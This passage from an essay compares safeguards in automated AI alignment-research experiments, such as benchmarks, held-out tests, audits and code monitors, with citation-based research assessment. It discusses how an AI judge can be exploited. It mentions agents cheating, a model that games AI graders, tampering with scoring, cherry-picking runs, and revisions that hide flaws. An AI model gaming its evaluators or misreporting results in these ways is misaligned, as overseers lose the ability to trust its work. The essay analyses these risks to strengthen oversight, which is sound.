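| Safeguard in the Anthropic experiment | Closest counterpart |
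|---|---|
| Several benchmarks instead of one | CoARA's commitment to recognise many kinds of contribution |
| A held-out test for the winning method | REF panels, which grade papers afresh after universities have selected them |
| A separate audit in new situations | The Leiden Manifesto's rule that numbers should support expert judgement |
| A check on general abilities | The manifesto's advice to watch for side effects |
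| A written account of each method before its result is known | Published procedures and open citation data, which let others check a score |
| A monitor that reads the agents' code | Searches for citation cartels |

The geometric mean suits safety better than it suits research assessment. A model that readily helps criminals isn't safe, even if it never flatters its users. But a committee that values many kinds of contribution should let a brilliant software developer make up for a short list of papers, and the geometric mean would give that person zero.

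The third counterpart is also loose, because the Petri audit replaces experts with another AI model. People did check each benchmark before using it, by reading about 25 questions and 25 answers. But the experiment had no equivalent of a panel that reads the final work closely.

Citation metrics never had a true held-out test, because citations are public and researchers always know what the evaluator will count. Overseers of AI are better placed here, provided they keep the test hidden and don't use it too often. Baig and colleagues suggest using TASTE as a held-out test for training methods that aim to improve a model's research judgement, and they share it only on request. But TASTE has only 92 pairs, so a lab that tried 20 useless training methods could expect the best one to score about 60% by chance.

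### Where the comparison breaks down

Researchers take years to respond to metrics, so outsiders had time to study how Australia's publication formula and Italy's promotion rules changed behaviour. Anthropic's agents scored about 150 methods in at most 48 hours. A scientist who publishes five papers a year would need 30 years to receive that much feedback. If developers train a model directly on an AI judge's scores, the model can receive thousands of scores in a day and adjust to all of them.

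A model may therefore learn mainly to exploit a weakness in the judge that few authors would discover. There are already hints of this. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, even where the user wanted something else, though this is one commentator's impression rather than a measurement.

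Another Anthropic experiment shows how a check can become a target. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 choose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions, and the best reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. That is impressive for so little work, but the score came from Petri, which had served as the independent audit in the main experiments. Because Petri's score was now the target, the result needs a new audit.

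Speed can also help the overseers. A university that has spent ten years hiring people based on journal impact factors can't undo those decisions, but a lab that discovers a flawed judge can discard the model and retrain it. This only helps if the lab notices the flaw before it relies on the model.

An AI judge and the system it judges may also run on the same model, and so reason in similar ways. There was no such overlap between an Italian professor and the citation database that counted his references, but in the main Anthropic experiments, Opus 4.8 both devised the methods and checked the code for violations. AI evaluators can favour text like their own and make similar mistakes, and agents can pick up cheating from one another.

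Suppose an AI researcher makes a serious error in 10% of its studies. An unrelated judge that catches 80% of those errors leaves 2% of the studies wrong. If the judge is the same model as the researcher and catches only 20% because it tends to make the same errors, it leaves 8% wrong. Using a different company's model should reduce this overlap but probably not eliminate it, because models from different companies learn from much of the same text. Chen and colleagues also warn that their agents weren't trying hard to escape detection. A model that pursued a high score more aggressively might tamper with the scoring or report only its luckiest runs.

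The most serious difference is that researchers may discover some errors in alignment research too late to correct them. When a journal rejects a good paper, the author can submit it elsewhere, and readers may recognise an unusual idea 15 years later. If an AI judge wrongly approves a safety method, a lab may rely on that method in a powerful model and might not see clear evidence of the mistake until it causes harm.

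A test on today's models can't rule this out. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether their improvements survive extensive further training. They also expect some faults to appear only when a model works independently for days, and others to be so rare or new that nobody has built a benchmark for them. A funder can audit rejected proposals and find out within months how reviewers rate them, but a lab may have to build a much more capable model before it can find out whether a safety method works on it.

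### Research that is hard to supervise

According to Chen and colleagues, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, 2026) concludes that an automated researcher can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because flawed human judgement lets its errors pass undetected. This can happen even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone.

Letting AI agents revise and resubmit rejected studies could even raise the share of accepted studies that are flawed. Suppose agents write 100 safety studies, of which 20 have serious flaws. Reviewers catch 16 of the flawed studies and accept the other 84 studies, including 4 flawed ones. The agents then revise the 16 until the reviewers accept them. If half the revisions fix the flaw and half only remove the signs of it, 12 of the 100 accepted studies are flawed. The share has risen from about 5% to 12%, while the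 reviewers' records show that the agents answered every criticism.

Chen and colleagues reply that their tasks avoid the problem because an objective benchmark, not a fallible person, decides whether a fix works. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, a post on the LessWrong forum, frmsaul (2026) defends a similar division of labour. AI agents, even ones people don't fully trust, could work on safety problems where progress is measured by a number anyone can verify, such as how often a model resists attempts to make it break its rules. Human researchers would then have more time to decide which numbers matter, work out how AI could cause harm and interpret surprising results.

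This is a sensible way to use AI now, but it shifts the difficult judgement to whoever decides that a benchmark for deception measures deception. Universities made a similar decision badly when they took impact factors as a measure of good papers. The word "objective" is also a little generous, because some of the benchmarks in the Anthropic experiments use a language model to grade answers. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to research without such tests.

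Supporters of automation can also point out that human judgement of this research is already poor. The researchers in the TASTE study initially agreed with each other barely more often than chance, so an AI judge doesn't have to be very good to match one hurried expert. Baig and colleagues show that discussion and confidence ratings can produce more consistent human judgements to test AI against. That helps with careless errors, but it doesn't resolve the objection from Bowkis and colleagues, because people who agree after a discussion may still share a mistake.

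People can partly test an AI judge by creating cases where they already know the right answer. A lab could plant subtle errors in finished safety studies, as the AAAI organisers did with published papers, and count how many an AI judge and a group of human reviewers each miss. Errors that both miss are the most informative because they would go unnoticed in practice. The test would do little to show whether the judge can tell if a study asked the right question. For now, letting an AI judge rank proposals for people to read is much safer than letting it decide which safety results a lab relies on. People can always read further down a list, but they may never recheck a result that the judge has approved.
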